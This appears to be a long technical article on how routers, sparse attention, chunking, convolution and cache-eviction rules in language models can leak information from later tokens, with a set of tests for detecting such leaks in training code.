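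The sigmoid does not remove the other leak, which is in the selection. A sigmoid never changes the order of the scores, so the expert still takes "some" when "tea" follows and skips it when "wine" follows. Do and colleagues use the same fact about the softmax in one of their proofs, noting that it leaves the top-k selection unchanged.

Restricting the competition to one sequence protects different users' texts from one another, but the smaller pool raises the limit on the leak per token. The method Do and colleagues finally propose picks the highest-scoring token-expert pairs in the whole sequence, so it looks ahead in the same way as the training rule of Wen and colleagues.

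The experiment cannot show whether later tokens leak information into earlier outputs, because it compares prediction error and the number of dropped tokens. The sigmoid version did better on both, but a leak also lowers prediction error. A direct test would change a later token and check whether any earlier output changes.

### Comparison of the rules

Token choice with a bias from earlier batches is the safest of these options for a developer who wants causal training with few complications. Expert Threshold is the most promising alternative because it had a clearly lower loss under causal evaluation, but so far the evidence comes from one group and models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. The table assumes token choice without capacity limits.

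| Rule | Load balance | Look-ahead within a text | Depends on other texts in generation | Cost or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token choice with penalty | Approximate; busiest expert 52–72% over average | None | No | Penalty can conflict with prediction |
| Token choice with bias from earlier batches | Close over many texts; uneven in small batches | None | No | Perplexity 9.50, against 9.56 with penalty |
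| Bias from earlier tokens | Very even in small runs | None | No | Steps about 1% longer; effect on quality unknown |
| Expert Threshold | On target only on average | In the warm-up and when capacity limits apply | No | Loss 0.067 lower than token choice |
| Previous segment (Lory) | Not needed, since all experts merge | Within the first 256 tokens | No | Perplexity up to 13.9% lower than dense on books; coarse routing |
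| Earlier windows (Library of Layers) | Bias from earlier batches | None | No | About equal to dense at 1 billion parameters |
| Mixture of Tokens | Equal by construction | None if texts are separate | Yes | Loss 0.022 higher than expert choice; needs a group of texts |
| Expert choice at one position across texts | Equal by construction | None if texts are separate | Yes | Routes vary with the other users' texts |
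| Expert choice within a text, sigmoid scores | Equal by construction | Yes | No | Needs a different rule for generation |

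## The same leak in attention, convolution and byte-level models

Routers are not the only part of a sequence model that compares or combines tokens. Sparse attention ranks them, chunking models average them, and long convolutions and normalisers sum over them. Any of these operations can leak information from later tokens, and the same rule prevents the leak in every case:

*Every statistic that a model uses at position t must come from positions up to t, or from values fixed before the model reads the text.*

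A statistic here is any number that summarises several positions, such as a rank, a cutoff, an average, a chunk boundary or a sum.

### Clusters and sorted blocks

Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces the computation by letting each query attend to only some of the keys. *Efficient Content-Based Sparse Attention with Routing Transformers* (2020) describes the Routing Transformer, in which tokens attend only to others in the same cluster. Each cluster has a centre, a vector updated slowly during training. The paper's main equation assigns each token to the nearest centre. This is token choice, and it leaks nothing because the assignment depends only on the token's own vector.

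Clusters formed this way differ in size, which wastes time on parallel hardware. The published algorithm therefore has each centre take the n/k tokens closest to it, where n is the number of tokens in the sequence and k the number of centres. This is expert choice, with centres in place of experts. A causal mask then stops queries from attending to later keys in their cluster, but does not affect which tokens the cluster contains.

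Suppose a cluster centre takes the two most similar of four tokens, and the first three have similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to it. If the fourth has similarity 0.2, the cluster contains tokens 1 and 2, and token 2 attends to token 1. If the fourth has similarity 0.7, the cluster contains tokens 1 and 4, and token 2 gets no output from the cluster. The output at position 2 therefore depends on token 4, even though no token attends to a later one in either case. The paper discusses the mask but not this dependence, which is an inference from its algorithm.

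The theorem about stored cutoffs also applies here. For WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the model had 10 layers, 8 clustering heads per layer and 16 centres, with sequences of 4,096 tokens. If every layer used clustering and each head had its own centres, 16-bit similarities could leak up to 5 bits per token, ignoring ties. The model reached a perplexity of 15.8, compared with 18.3 for the earlier Transformer-XL, an improvement of 0.21 bits per token. The 5-bit limit is much larger than this improvement, so it cannot rule out that a leak produced some of it. Assigning each token to its nearest centre during evaluation would remove the leak, but changing the rule could itself make the model worse.

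*Sparse Sinkhorn Attention* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) addresses causality explicitly. The model divides a text into blocks, and a small network computes a matrix that rearranges them. Each token attends to its own block and to the block that the matrix moves into that position, which may come from far away in the text. In the causal version, a mask hides any block that moves to an earlier position.

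The matrix can also leak information. The network normally uses the sum of all the tokens in a block to decide where to send it, so the decision would give the block's early tokens information about its later ones. The causal version uses a running sum that stops at the block's first token.

The last problem is Sinkhorn normalisation, which repeatedly divides each row and each column of the matrix by its total until every row and column adds up to one. A column's total includes entries from later blocks. If blocks 1 and 2 each contribute 2 to a column, block 1's share is 0.5, but it falls to 0.25 if block 2 contributes 6 instead. Tay and colleagues mask later blocks out of these totals. Without this masking, the leak could be worse than one from a hard cutoff, because gradients pass through the matrix and training could make later tokens more informative.

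### Choosing blocks for each query

Several newer designs rank the keys, or blocks of keys, separately for each query and keep the best few. Queries do not share a limited set of places, so a later token cannot displace an earlier one. The choice for query t is causal if the ranking uses only keys up to t. This condition is easy to meet for single keys but harder for blocks, because the layer ranks a block by a summary of its contents, and the query's own block is still incomplete.

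*MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a method that Moonshot AI uses for long requests to its Kimi models, scores each block of tokens by the dot product of the query and the average of the block's keys. With blocks of four, token 6 is in the block of tokens 5 to 8, so in training that block's average includes the keys of tokens 7 and 8. If the layer ranked this block against earlier ones, tokens 7 and 8 could affect whether it was selected and which earlier block it displaced. MoBA therefore always includes the query's own block, with a causal mask inside it, and excludes all later blocks. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) and *Native Position Reindexing for Sparse Attention* (2026) use the same rule.

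A result in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) helps separate what causality requires from what only helps training. Early versions of the model always included the first block of the text and a window of nearby tokens to keep training stable. Removing both requirements had little effect on quality because the model learned to select those blocks anyway. The final version still always includes the incomplete block. Ranking that block by an average over the whole block would leak information from later tokens, and training could not fix this.

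Preventing leaks takes more care when blocks are summarised at several levels. *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines neighbouring blocks into larger ones until one block covers the whole text. For each query, the search starts with the largest block and looks inside only the most promising blocks at each level. With 4,096 tokens and a smallest block size of 64, token 1,000 belongs to seven nested blocks, ranging from tokens 961–1,024 to tokens 1–4,096. In training, the average for each of these blocks includes tokens that come after token 1,000.

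Tang and colleagues keep these seven blocks without ranking them, exclude every block that starts after the query, and rank the rest. This is sufficient because each block is a continuous stretch of text, so only the block containing the query can have tokens on both sides of it, and the ranked blocks lie entirely in the past. A separate mask hides tokens after the query when the layer computes attention inside the selected blocks.

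### Merging tokens into chunks

A model can also save computation by merging neighbouring tokens, which is especially useful when its tokens are single characters or bytes. *Hierarchical Transformers Are More Efficient Language Models* (Nawrot, Tworkowski et al., 2021) introduced Hourglass, whose first layers process every token. The model then merges each group of k vectors into one, runs its middle layers on the shorter sequence, and copies each result back to k positions. A residual connection adds the vectors from before the merge, and a few more layers process every token.

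With k = 2 and simple averaging, positions 1 and 2 both receive (h₁ + h₂)/2, where hₜ is the vector at position t before the merge. Position 1 must predict token 2, and it already has h₁ from the residual connection. Doubling the average and subtracting h₁ leaves h₂, which the first layers computed from token 2. The middle layers change the average, but they could learn to preserve this information. The leak can therefore fully reveal token 2, whereas a dropped token gives only a yes-or-no hint.

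The remedy is to shift the sequence k − 1 places to the right before merging. For k = 3, a dash stands for padding:

| Shift | Merged vector for positions 1–3 | Merged vector for positions 4–6 | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h₁, h₂, h₃ | h₄, h₅, h₆ | Position 1 receives h₂ and h₃ |
| 1 | –, h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄, h₅ | Position 1 receives h₂ |
| 2 | –, –, h₁ | h₂, h₃, h₄ | None |

With a shift of k − 1, the newest vector in a chunk comes from the first position that receives the merged result. Any smaller shift adds a vector from a later position, so k − 1 is the smallest safe shift.

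Because of the shift, position 6 gets no information about tokens 5 and 6 from the middle layers. If the model had no layers that process every token, it would have to predict tokens 5, 6 and 7 from only tokens 1 to 4. Nawrot and colleagues note that a single such layer solves this problem. On enwik8, a benchmark of Wikipedia text, Hourglass reached 0.98 bits per character with 146 million parameters, while Transformer-XL reached 0.99 with 277 million, so merging can be worthwhile despite the delay.

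*BCMT* (2026) applies a similar delay to whole blocks. Every token in a block receives the same memory vector, which the model builds only from preceding blocks.

### Where a chunk ends

Fixed chunks cut across words, so some models choose the boundaries from the text. This adds another possible leak, because a boundary can reveal what comes next. If a model ends each chunk just before a space, a boundary after the "t" of "cat" shows that the next character is a space. A boundary after the space reveals nothing new. *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (Nawrot, Chorowski and colleagues, 2022) places boundaries after spaces for this reason in one version of its model.

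Boundaries from a standard tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, are not causal either. The 2022 paper gives the example of "civil aviatio", which a tokenizer may split differently once the final "n" is added. In training, the tokenizer processes the whole sentence, so boundaries in the first part can depend on later characters. In generation, it would have to retokenize the incomplete text after every character, and earlier boundaries could move.

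Nawrot and colleagues instead train a small network to predict each boundary from the current vector, which depends only on the text so far. The training labels come from the tokenizer and depend on later text, but they enter only the loss, like the token counts in a load-balancing penalty. Each position then receives the vector of the latest completed chunk, so a position in the middle of a chunk uses the previous chunk's vector.

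H-Net, a byte-level model from 2025, starts a new chunk where a byte's vector differs enough from the previous byte's. It represents each chunk by the vector of its first byte instead of an average over the chunk. Both steps are causal because every position in the chunk is at or after that first byte.

### Convolution by Fourier transform

Some sequence models use long convolutions instead of attention. For inputs u₀, u₁, … and learned coefficients h₀, h₁, …, a causal convolution computes

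yₜ = h₀uₜ + h₁uₜ₋₁ + … + hₜu₀.

The formula contains no later inputs, so it needs no mask. Computing it directly takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the length. Programs therefore usually apply a fast Fourier transform to both sequences, multiply the results, and transform back. But without further precautions, this computes a circular convolution, in which the end of the text wraps round to the beginning. For four inputs, the result is

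y₀ = h₀u₀ + h₃u₁ + h₂u₂ + h₁u₃

y₁ = h₁u₀ + h₀u₁ + h₃u₂ + h₂u₃

y₂ = h₂u₀ + h₁u₁ + h₀u₂ + h₃u₃

y₃ = h₃u₀ + h₂u₁ + h₁u₂ + h₀u₃

Only y₃ is correct. The first output contains the entire future.

A model can easily learn to exploit this leak. In the first three lines, h₃ multiplies the next input, which the model has to predict. If the coefficients are free parameters, training can turn h₃ into a channel for the next token. The model loses almost nothing by this, because the only use of h₃ in a causal convolution is to connect the last position to the first. The same holds for the last coefficient at any length.

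Zero-padding solves the problem. The program appends four zeros to each sequence, uses a transform of length 8, and keeps the first four outputs. The first output is then

y₀ = h₀u₀ + h₇u₁ + h₆u₂ + h₅u₃,

and since h₅, h₆ and h₇ are all zero, only h₀u₀ remains. In general, a padded length of at least 2n − 1 ensures that every later input meets a zero coefficient. The transform still mixes all the inputs in its intermediate steps, so a change to a later token can alter an earlier output slightly through rounding.

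### Running totals instead of full totals

A sum over the whole text can leak even if it only sets the scale of an output. Huang and Raza (2026), in *Gaussian Mixture Attention*, replace direct comparisons between tokens with a memory of K slots. Each token writes its value vector Vⱼ into slot k with weight wⱼₖ. To read at position i with weights rᵢₖ, the layer computes

Oᵢ = Σₖ rᵢₖ Mₖ / Σₖ rᵢₖ Zₖ,

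where Mₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖVⱼ is the content of slot k and Zₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ is the total weight written to it. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

For language modelling, both sums have to stop at position i. Suppose a developer corrected only M. Token 1 writes V₁ to slot 1 with weight 1, and reads with weights of 0.9 for slot 1 and 0.1 for slot 2. If token 2 also writes to slot 1, the denominator is 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 and the output at position 1 is 0.5V₁. If token 2 writes to slot 2, the denominator is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the output is 0.9V₁. The length of the output therefore reveals which slot token 2 wrote to. If both sums include only token 1, the output is V₁ in either case.

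Huang and Raza compute these prefix sums as running totals, so the amount of computation still grows linearly with the length of the text. Their causal model did better on WikiText-103 than two other linear attention methods, but worse than standard attention and Mamba, a recurrent design.

*Topology Hub Optimal Transport* (Forde, 2026) describes a harder case, in which tokens exchange information with their neighbours and, over longer distances, through a few shared hubs. The original method gives each token a capacity, which limits how much it can send or receive, and uses Sinkhorn normalisation to match the attention weights to these capacities. It uses information from later tokens when it sorts all the tokens' scores to set the capacities, and again when it computes column totals.

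The causal version sets each capacity from the token's own score and a learned threshold, and divides the text into chunks of 32 tokens. When a chunk is complete, its tokens write to the hubs, and later chunks read the running totals. Tokens in a chunk may influence one another in both directions during the write, because no position in that chunk reads the result. Instead, each token reads the hub totals from earlier chunks and nearby tokens up to itself. The column totals include only earlier queries. Forde changed later inputs and computed gradients with respect to them, and found exactly zero effect on earlier outputs.

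Each capacity includes a term 1/L, where L is the length of the sequence. This is harmless if L is the same for every text, but if L varied, the term would leak the text's length to the first token. A test that changes later tokens but keeps their number the same would not detect this leak.

### Dropping stored keys and values

When a transformer generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the text. To save memory, a program can drop the keys that have received the least attention from later queries. This rule is causal if each removal affects only later positions, but it leaks information if removals apply to the whole text.

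Suppose that the cache has room for only one of keys 1 and 2, and the fourth token is either "tea" or "wine". These are invented totals of the attention each key has received:

| Queries counted | Key 1 | Key 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positions 1–3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Positions 1–4, if token 4 is "tea" | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Positions 1–4, if token 4 is "wine" | 1.4 | 1.7 |

After position 4, the program drops key 2 if the token was "tea" and key 1 if it was "wine". This is safe during generation, because position 3 has already made its prediction. But in a parallel training pass, a program might compute the totals for the whole text, drop the losing key, and run attention with the remaining keys. Position 3 would then be missing key 2 if the next token is "tea" and key 1 if it is "wine", so the missing key would reveal the token it has to predict.

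A training program can avoid this by giving each query its own mask. If a key is removed after position 4, the mask hides it from position 5 onwards, and positions 1 to 4 still use it. A program can also read a whole prompt, drop keys according to their totals, and then write an answer. But it should not use the remaining keys to measure how well the model predicts the prompt, because the loss would be too low.

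Tay and colleagues give a related warning about SortCut, a version of their method that sorts the blocks and keeps only the first few for every query. They limit its use to encoders, which read a complete input, unless the model recomputes the attention at every generation step.

### Proving causality by induction

The layer-by-layer proof that a masked transformer is causal extends to all these designs, as long as every statistic a layer uses at position t comes from vectors at positions up to t. A developer therefore needs to check only each layer's statistics. Forde's proof checks the capacities, hub totals, nearby keys and column totals, and then uses induction over the rounds of normalisation.

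Sun, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *InfuseLoop*, needed a more careful proof because their model passes information from later predictions to earlier ones. It runs the same stack of layers several times for each prediction, and overlaps the runs for different predictions to save time. With three runs, or loops, the schedule for two neighbouring predictions is:

| Step | Prediction of token 11 | Prediction of token 12 |
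|---|---|---|
| 8 | Loop 1, adds token 8 | – |
| 9 | Loop 2, adds token 9 | Loop 1, adds token 9 |
| 10 | Loop 3, adds token 10 | Loop 2, adds token 10 |
| 11 | – | Loop 3, adds token 11 |

Whether a value is causal depends on which tokens went into computing it, not on its index. At step 10, the third loop for token 11 also receives the result of the first loop for token 12. This is not a leak, because the model computed that result at step 9, when it had only tokens up to 9. In Hourglass, by contrast, the merged vector at position 1 contains token 2.

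The proof shows by induction that every state computed at step c depends only on tokens up to c. Each loop at step c combines token c with results from step c − 1, which by assumption depend only on tokens up to c − 1. Within the step, a second induction runs over the layers, where attention uses only positions up to c.

Sun, Hu and colleagues also prove that training and generation perform the same computation on a given text, apart from rounding. Training runs each loop at all positions before starting the next loop, while generation goes step by step, but every state receives the same inputs either way. Causality alone does not guarantee this, since a model can use one causal rule in training and a different one in generation.

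In short training runs with eight loops, adding the results from later predictions lowered the validation loss from 3.280 to 3.244. A leak could also lower the loss. The proof rules out a leak in the design, but a programming error could still introduce one.

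## How to test a model for leakage

Five tests can reveal a leak in the program that runs a model, whether the leak comes from the design or from a programming error. A developer needs more than one test, because a test that reliably catches leaks through attention or convolution can miss a leak through a router.

### Changing later tokens

The most direct test follows from the definition of a causal model:

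1. Run the model on a text and save every layer's output at every position.
2. Replace all the tokens after position t with different ones, keeping the length the same.
3. Run the model again and compare the outputs at positions 1 to t.

Any difference too large to be rounding error is a leak, whatever part of the model causes it. *The Mask Is Not the Model* describes a version of this test that changes only the last token and reports the first layer where an earlier position differs. The researchers inserted 192 faults into eight public models. The test identified the right layer every time, while inspecting the attention masks revealed none of the faults.

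But these faults were easy to detect because almost any change to the last token altered earlier outputs. They included shifting a layer's output by one position and adding an average over the whole text. A leak through a router with a hard cutoff appears only if the change moves a score across the cutoff. In the "tea" and "wine" example, replacing "tea" with "wine" changes the output at position 3, but replacing it with a word that scores 0.3 changes nothing. *The Mask Is Not the Model* lists leaks triggered only by rare inputs as untested.

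Whether the test detects leakage also depends on which token is changed. Suppose an Hourglass model merges tokens in pairs without the shift that prevents leakage. Changing token 10 alters the output at position 9, which is in the same pair, but changing token 9 affects no earlier position because it begins a new pair. A developer should therefore try several values of t, both odd and even.

Comparing losses is less reliable than comparing outputs. One common check shuffles the second half of a text and looks for a change in the loss on the first half. It missed 25 of 96 inserted faults, nearly all of them leaks that reach only one position ahead. If the shuffle starts at token 101, the last prediction included in the first-half loss is the one for token 100, made at position 99. A one-position leak gives position 99 access to token 100, which the shuffle has not moved, so the loss does not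 change.

### How many edits to try

Suppose that a random edit changes an earlier route with probability p, and that a developer tries n independent edits on different texts. The probability that none of them reveals the leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, the developer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 1/1,000, this gives 2,995 edits, or about 3,000.

| Chance that one edit changes an earlier route | Edits for a 95% chance of seeing it | Edits for a 99% chance |
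|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If 3,000 edits reveal no leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true leakage rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only for similar texts and edits. Three thousand edits to the same ten texts would be much weaker evidence. The test is quick for small models. A scan of a 135-million-parameter model took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 3,000 scans would take 5 to 25 minutes.

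Ordinary expert choice should fail the test almost at once. Suppose each of 16 experts takes an eighth of the pool, and the edit replaces the pool's last token with one whose scores are unrelated to the old ones. The chance that a given expert would take exactly one of the two tokens is 2 · ⅛ · ⅞, or 22%, and when that happens, some earlier token must gain or lose a place with that expert. If the experts behave independently, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 98%.

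Rare overflow is much harder to detect. With score-based dropping and one expert per token, if each expert overflows in one pool out of 2,000, only about one edit in 1,000 involves an overflowing expert. The developer can improve the odds by filling the later part of the text with copies of one word. Routers often send a given word to the same few experts, so the copies may overload one of them. A single confirmed change proves that there is a leak, but such edits can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

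### Following the gradient

Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, recommends using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, to find out which inputs an output depends on. For a language model, the test is:

1. Choose a position t and add up its output scores, each multiplied by a fixed random weight.
2. Compute the gradient of this sum with respect to the input vector at every position.
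3. Check that the gradient is zero at every position after t.

Karpathy suggests a plain sum of the model's outputs, which usually works. It fails if the outputs are probabilities instead of raw scores, because probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient is zero everywhere. A randomly weighted sum avoids this problem.

A gradient check tests all the later positions in one backward pass and rarely misses smooth leaks. *The Mask Is Not the Model* compared methods on four models and found that a gradient check located all 96 inserted faults, as did changing the last token.

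But a model that leaks only through top-k selection still passes the test. Because the cutoff is hard, a tiny change in a later token's score does not change which tokens are selected, so the gradient is zero. A leaky expert-choice model would therefore be more likely to pass if it used the sigmoid scores that Do and colleagues proposed.

The test can also give a false positive. Neitemeier and colleagues' method adds a correction to the router's gradients that doesn't affect the current outputs, and such a correction could give later tokens a nonzero gradient. The developer should switch the correction off during the test. The test can't be run on some models, because it needs a working gradient for every operation, and compressed weights and some custom GPU programs don't provide one.

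### Comparing a full pass with generation

The third test compares the two ways of running a model:

1. Run the whole text in one parallel pass and save the output at each position.
2. Give the model the same text one token at a time, as in generation, but always supply the true next token instead of sampling one.
3. Compare the two outputs at every position.

The second run cannot use later tokens because the program has not supplied them yet. If the outputs agree, later tokens did not affect the parallel pass's outputs on that text.

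This test also finds outputs that depend on the length of the text, which replacing tokens can't reveal. Suppose a layer has 8 experts and a capacity factor of 1. Each expert has 8 places when the model runs on 64 tokens, but only 4 when it runs on the first 32. Under first come, first served, the fifth token to choose an expert gets a place when the model runs on all 64 tokens but is dropped when it runs on 32. If all training texts have the same length, this dependence on length gives the model no information about later words, but it still makes training differ from generation, which can make the model worse.

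A library can require every layer to pass this comparison. *SequenceLayers* (Skerry-Ryan, Salazar and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind library in which each layer has one method for whole sequences and another for successive blocks, and the two must give identical results. The results must also stay the same if the program adds padding at the end of a text or reorders the texts in a batch. An expert-choice layer that pools tokens across texts would break the padding rule if the padding competed for places.

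A mismatch can have causes other than information leaking from later tokens. In 2026, developers of Hugging Face's Transformers library fixed an error in its code for Qwen3.5 and two other model families (*Fix GDN linear attention multi-token cached forward*). These models carry a summary of the earlier text from one step to the next. The code used this summary when processing a single new token but silently started from zero when processing several together. As a result, the first of 16 new tokens got a different output than it would have got alone.

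The symptom appeared in speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having the model check several proposed tokens together. The model's predictions collapsed to words that were frequent in the context. Changing the later tokens would not have exposed the error, because the output depended on their number, not their content. The developers added a unit test that compares the first output of a multi-token run with the output for the same token alone. With the old code, the two outputs differed in every element.

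Rounding error causes more trouble here than in the other tests because the two runs do their arithmetic differently. On a model with no leak, *The Mask Is Not the Model* measured a difference of 0.000185, which exceeded the threshold of 0.0001 and raised a false alarm. The inserted faults produced differences of around 10, so a higher threshold would have separated them from rounding error.

### Comparing routes

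In a model with routers, the developer should also compare the routes themselves:

1. Run a prefix and record every router score, the experts that process each token, and any dropped tokens.
2. Run the same prefix with a continuation and record the same things.
3. Compare the records for the tokens in the prefix, starting with the first routed layer.

A route either changes or it doesn't, so this test reveals changes that barely affect the output, such as the loss of an expert with a very small weight. It misses leaks, for example through attention, that don't change any route.

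A token's router scores help explain why its route changed. In the first routed layer, a prefix token's scores should depend only on the tokens up to that point. If its scores are the same in both runs but its route differs, the selection must have depended on something other than that token. If its scores shifted slightly and two experts were almost tied, rounding is the more likely cause. Later layers are harder to interpret because one changed route alters all the vectors computed from it.

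A count of changed routes can be misleading on its own. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, answer 2,048 maths problems in SGLang, a program for generating text, and then ran the same text through Megatron, a program for training. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different route in at least one layer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to small numerical differences that change the choice when experts' scores are nearly tied, not to later tokens.

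Their remedy for unstable training can also help diagnose leakage. They recorded the routes from SGLang and made Megatron use them, which halved the divergence between the two sets of predictions and brought it close to that of a dense model. In a leakage test, a developer could force the longer run to use the routes from the prefix. If the difference in the outputs disappears, the routes caused it.

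### Changing the pool

The tests so far show whether later tokens can affect earlier outputs, but not whether the model has learned to use the effect. For that, the developer has to look at the loss:

1. Measure the loss on new text with the same routing as in training.
2. Shuffle the tokens among pools of the same size before routing, leaving the order of the text in the attention layers unchanged.
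3. Measure the loss again.

Wang and colleagues did this by training separate models. Evaluating one finished model takes less compute and avoids differences due to random seeds, but it gives a less clear result, because a change of routing can raise the loss even without a leak. Enlarging the pool instead has the same drawback. A model could pass this test and still leak, either because it has not yet learned to use the cue or because other effects hide the leak.

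Another approach is to train on a task that a causal model cannot learn. *Kan Extension Transformers* (2026) describes shuffling the target tokens in a batch and training briefly. Perplexity still fell towards 1 in models that received the true future tokens, which exposed an invalid path from the targets to the predictions.

A router reads the input text, not the separate list of targets, so randomising the text itself would be a better test for routing leaks. If each token is an independent, uniform choice from 1,024 possibilities, no causal model can average less than 10 bits per token on fresh text. A model that averages 9.9 bits must be getting at least 0.1 bits per token from future tokens. An average of 10 bits does not rule out a leak, because the router may treat random tokens differently from real ones, or the model may need more training to learn to use the leaked information.

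### Testing under training conditions

A leaky model can pass a test that is run in the wrong mode. Many models drop tokens in training but lift the capacity limits in use, so a developer who tests the serving program may never trigger the rule that causes the leak. The test should use the training program in training mode, with the real capacity limits, pool size and arrangement of texts across processors. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) does part of this. It checks outputs, gradients and prefixes in evaluation mode, then repeats the output check in training mode.

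Training mode adds two sources of false alarms. Many programs switch off some units or routes at random, so both runs must start from the same random seed. Some also update a bias or a threshold after each batch, so the developer has to restore the old values before the second run.

The test text must also be long enough to reveal leaks. *The Mask Is Not the Model* first tested models on 48 tokens and found no leaks. Longer texts revealed the same error in the Transformers code for two released models, Zamba2-1.2B and Nemotron-H-8B. Both models process text in chunks and pass a summary from each chunk to the next. The code summed these summaries along the wrong axis of an array, so later chunks could affect earlier ones.

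| Length of text in Nemotron-H (tokens) | Largest change before the edited token |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0 |
| 128 | 0 |
| 192 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 0.31 |
| 384 | 0.32 |

The error changed the outputs starting exactly at the first chunk boundary, after 128 tokens in Nemotron-H and 256 in Zamba2. Correcting the axis reduced the change to exactly zero. The error was in the plain PyTorch code, which runs when faster GPU programs are missing. The researchers could not test the faster version, so the finding doesn't show that either model was trained with a leak.

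Finally, the developer should check that the test can detect a known fault. Three Falcon-H1 models seemed perfectly causal in the first round, with no difference at any layer. But the test missed all 24 faults that the researchers inserted into each model, because the models had not loaded properly and gave the same output for every input. To check a routing test, the developer should insert a routing fault, such as switching one layer to expert choice with a small pool.

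### Separating leakage from rounding

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0. The order often depends on batch size, according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of AI services. Willison (2025) quotes research in which Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the unpredictability of such services to varying batch sizes.

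Optimox, a torchtune user, ran into this problem with Llama 3, a dense model. Running the same 256 tokens twice gave identical outputs, but after Optimox added one more token, as few as 2.4% of the earlier values matched exactly. This looked like a broken causal mask. The reply was that comparing values exactly is "not a great check".

Exact comparison works much better when both runs have the same shape. Replacing tokens keeps the length fixed, whereas adding them can change the order of operations. *The Mask Is Not the Model* found that four public models gave bit-identical outputs at earlier positions when the length was fixed.

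*Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) also runs the unchanged text twice and compares the outputs to measure numerical noise. A model passes only if both this difference and the difference caused by changing later bytes are at most 0.00001. The repeat run is a fair baseline only when the runs being compared have the same shape. In Optimox's case, the difference between repeat runs was exactly zero, so using it as the baseline would have made harmless rounding look like a leak.

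If a small difference remains, the developer can repeat the test in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors should shrink by a factor of hundreds of millions, while a leak should stay about the same size. The developer can also vary the size of the change to a later input. In Zamba2, a 10,000-fold larger change increased the effect on earlier outputs about 300-fold. In two other models, Granite and Jamba, the effect never rose above about 0.000015, and the researchers attributed it to rounding. A top-k leak follows neither pattern because it has no effect until a score crosses the cutoff, at which point the effect jumps.

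Some tests have to compare batches of different sizes. Batch-invariant programs remove the rounding differences by doing the arithmetic for each text in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, support this method. It reduced throughput by 56% in one of the paper's examples, but speed matters little in a test. *CoRun* (2026) gets consistent results with less overhead by padding the work to fixed shapes.

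Neither method removes the effects of routing. *DiFR* points out that the experts that process a token in an MoE model can depend on the other texts in the batch. To distinguish this effect from future-token leakage, the developer can run one trial that changes only the other texts and another that changes only the later tokens of the same text.

### An order for the tests

The cheap tests should come first, since they can save the cost of a training run:

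1. Set up the training program with its real capacity limits and batch layout, in 32-bit arithmetic. Run an unchanged text twice, then insert a known routing leak and confirm that the test detects it.
2. Remove the inserted leak. Replace the later tokens at several positions, on texts that span several chunks and pools, and compare outputs and routes in the same runs.
3. Check the gradient, which may reveal smooth leaks too weak to stand out from rounding.
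4. Compare the parallel pass with token-by-token generation to find errors that depend on length or stored values.
5. Try about 3,000 random edits on different texts, along with edits designed to overload an expert.
6. Shuffle the pools and measure the loss if the model looks ahead by design, or if an earlier test found a leak in a model that has already finished training.

Steps 1 and 2 are quick enough to repeat whenever someone changes the routing code, the GPU programs or the way texts are divided among processors.
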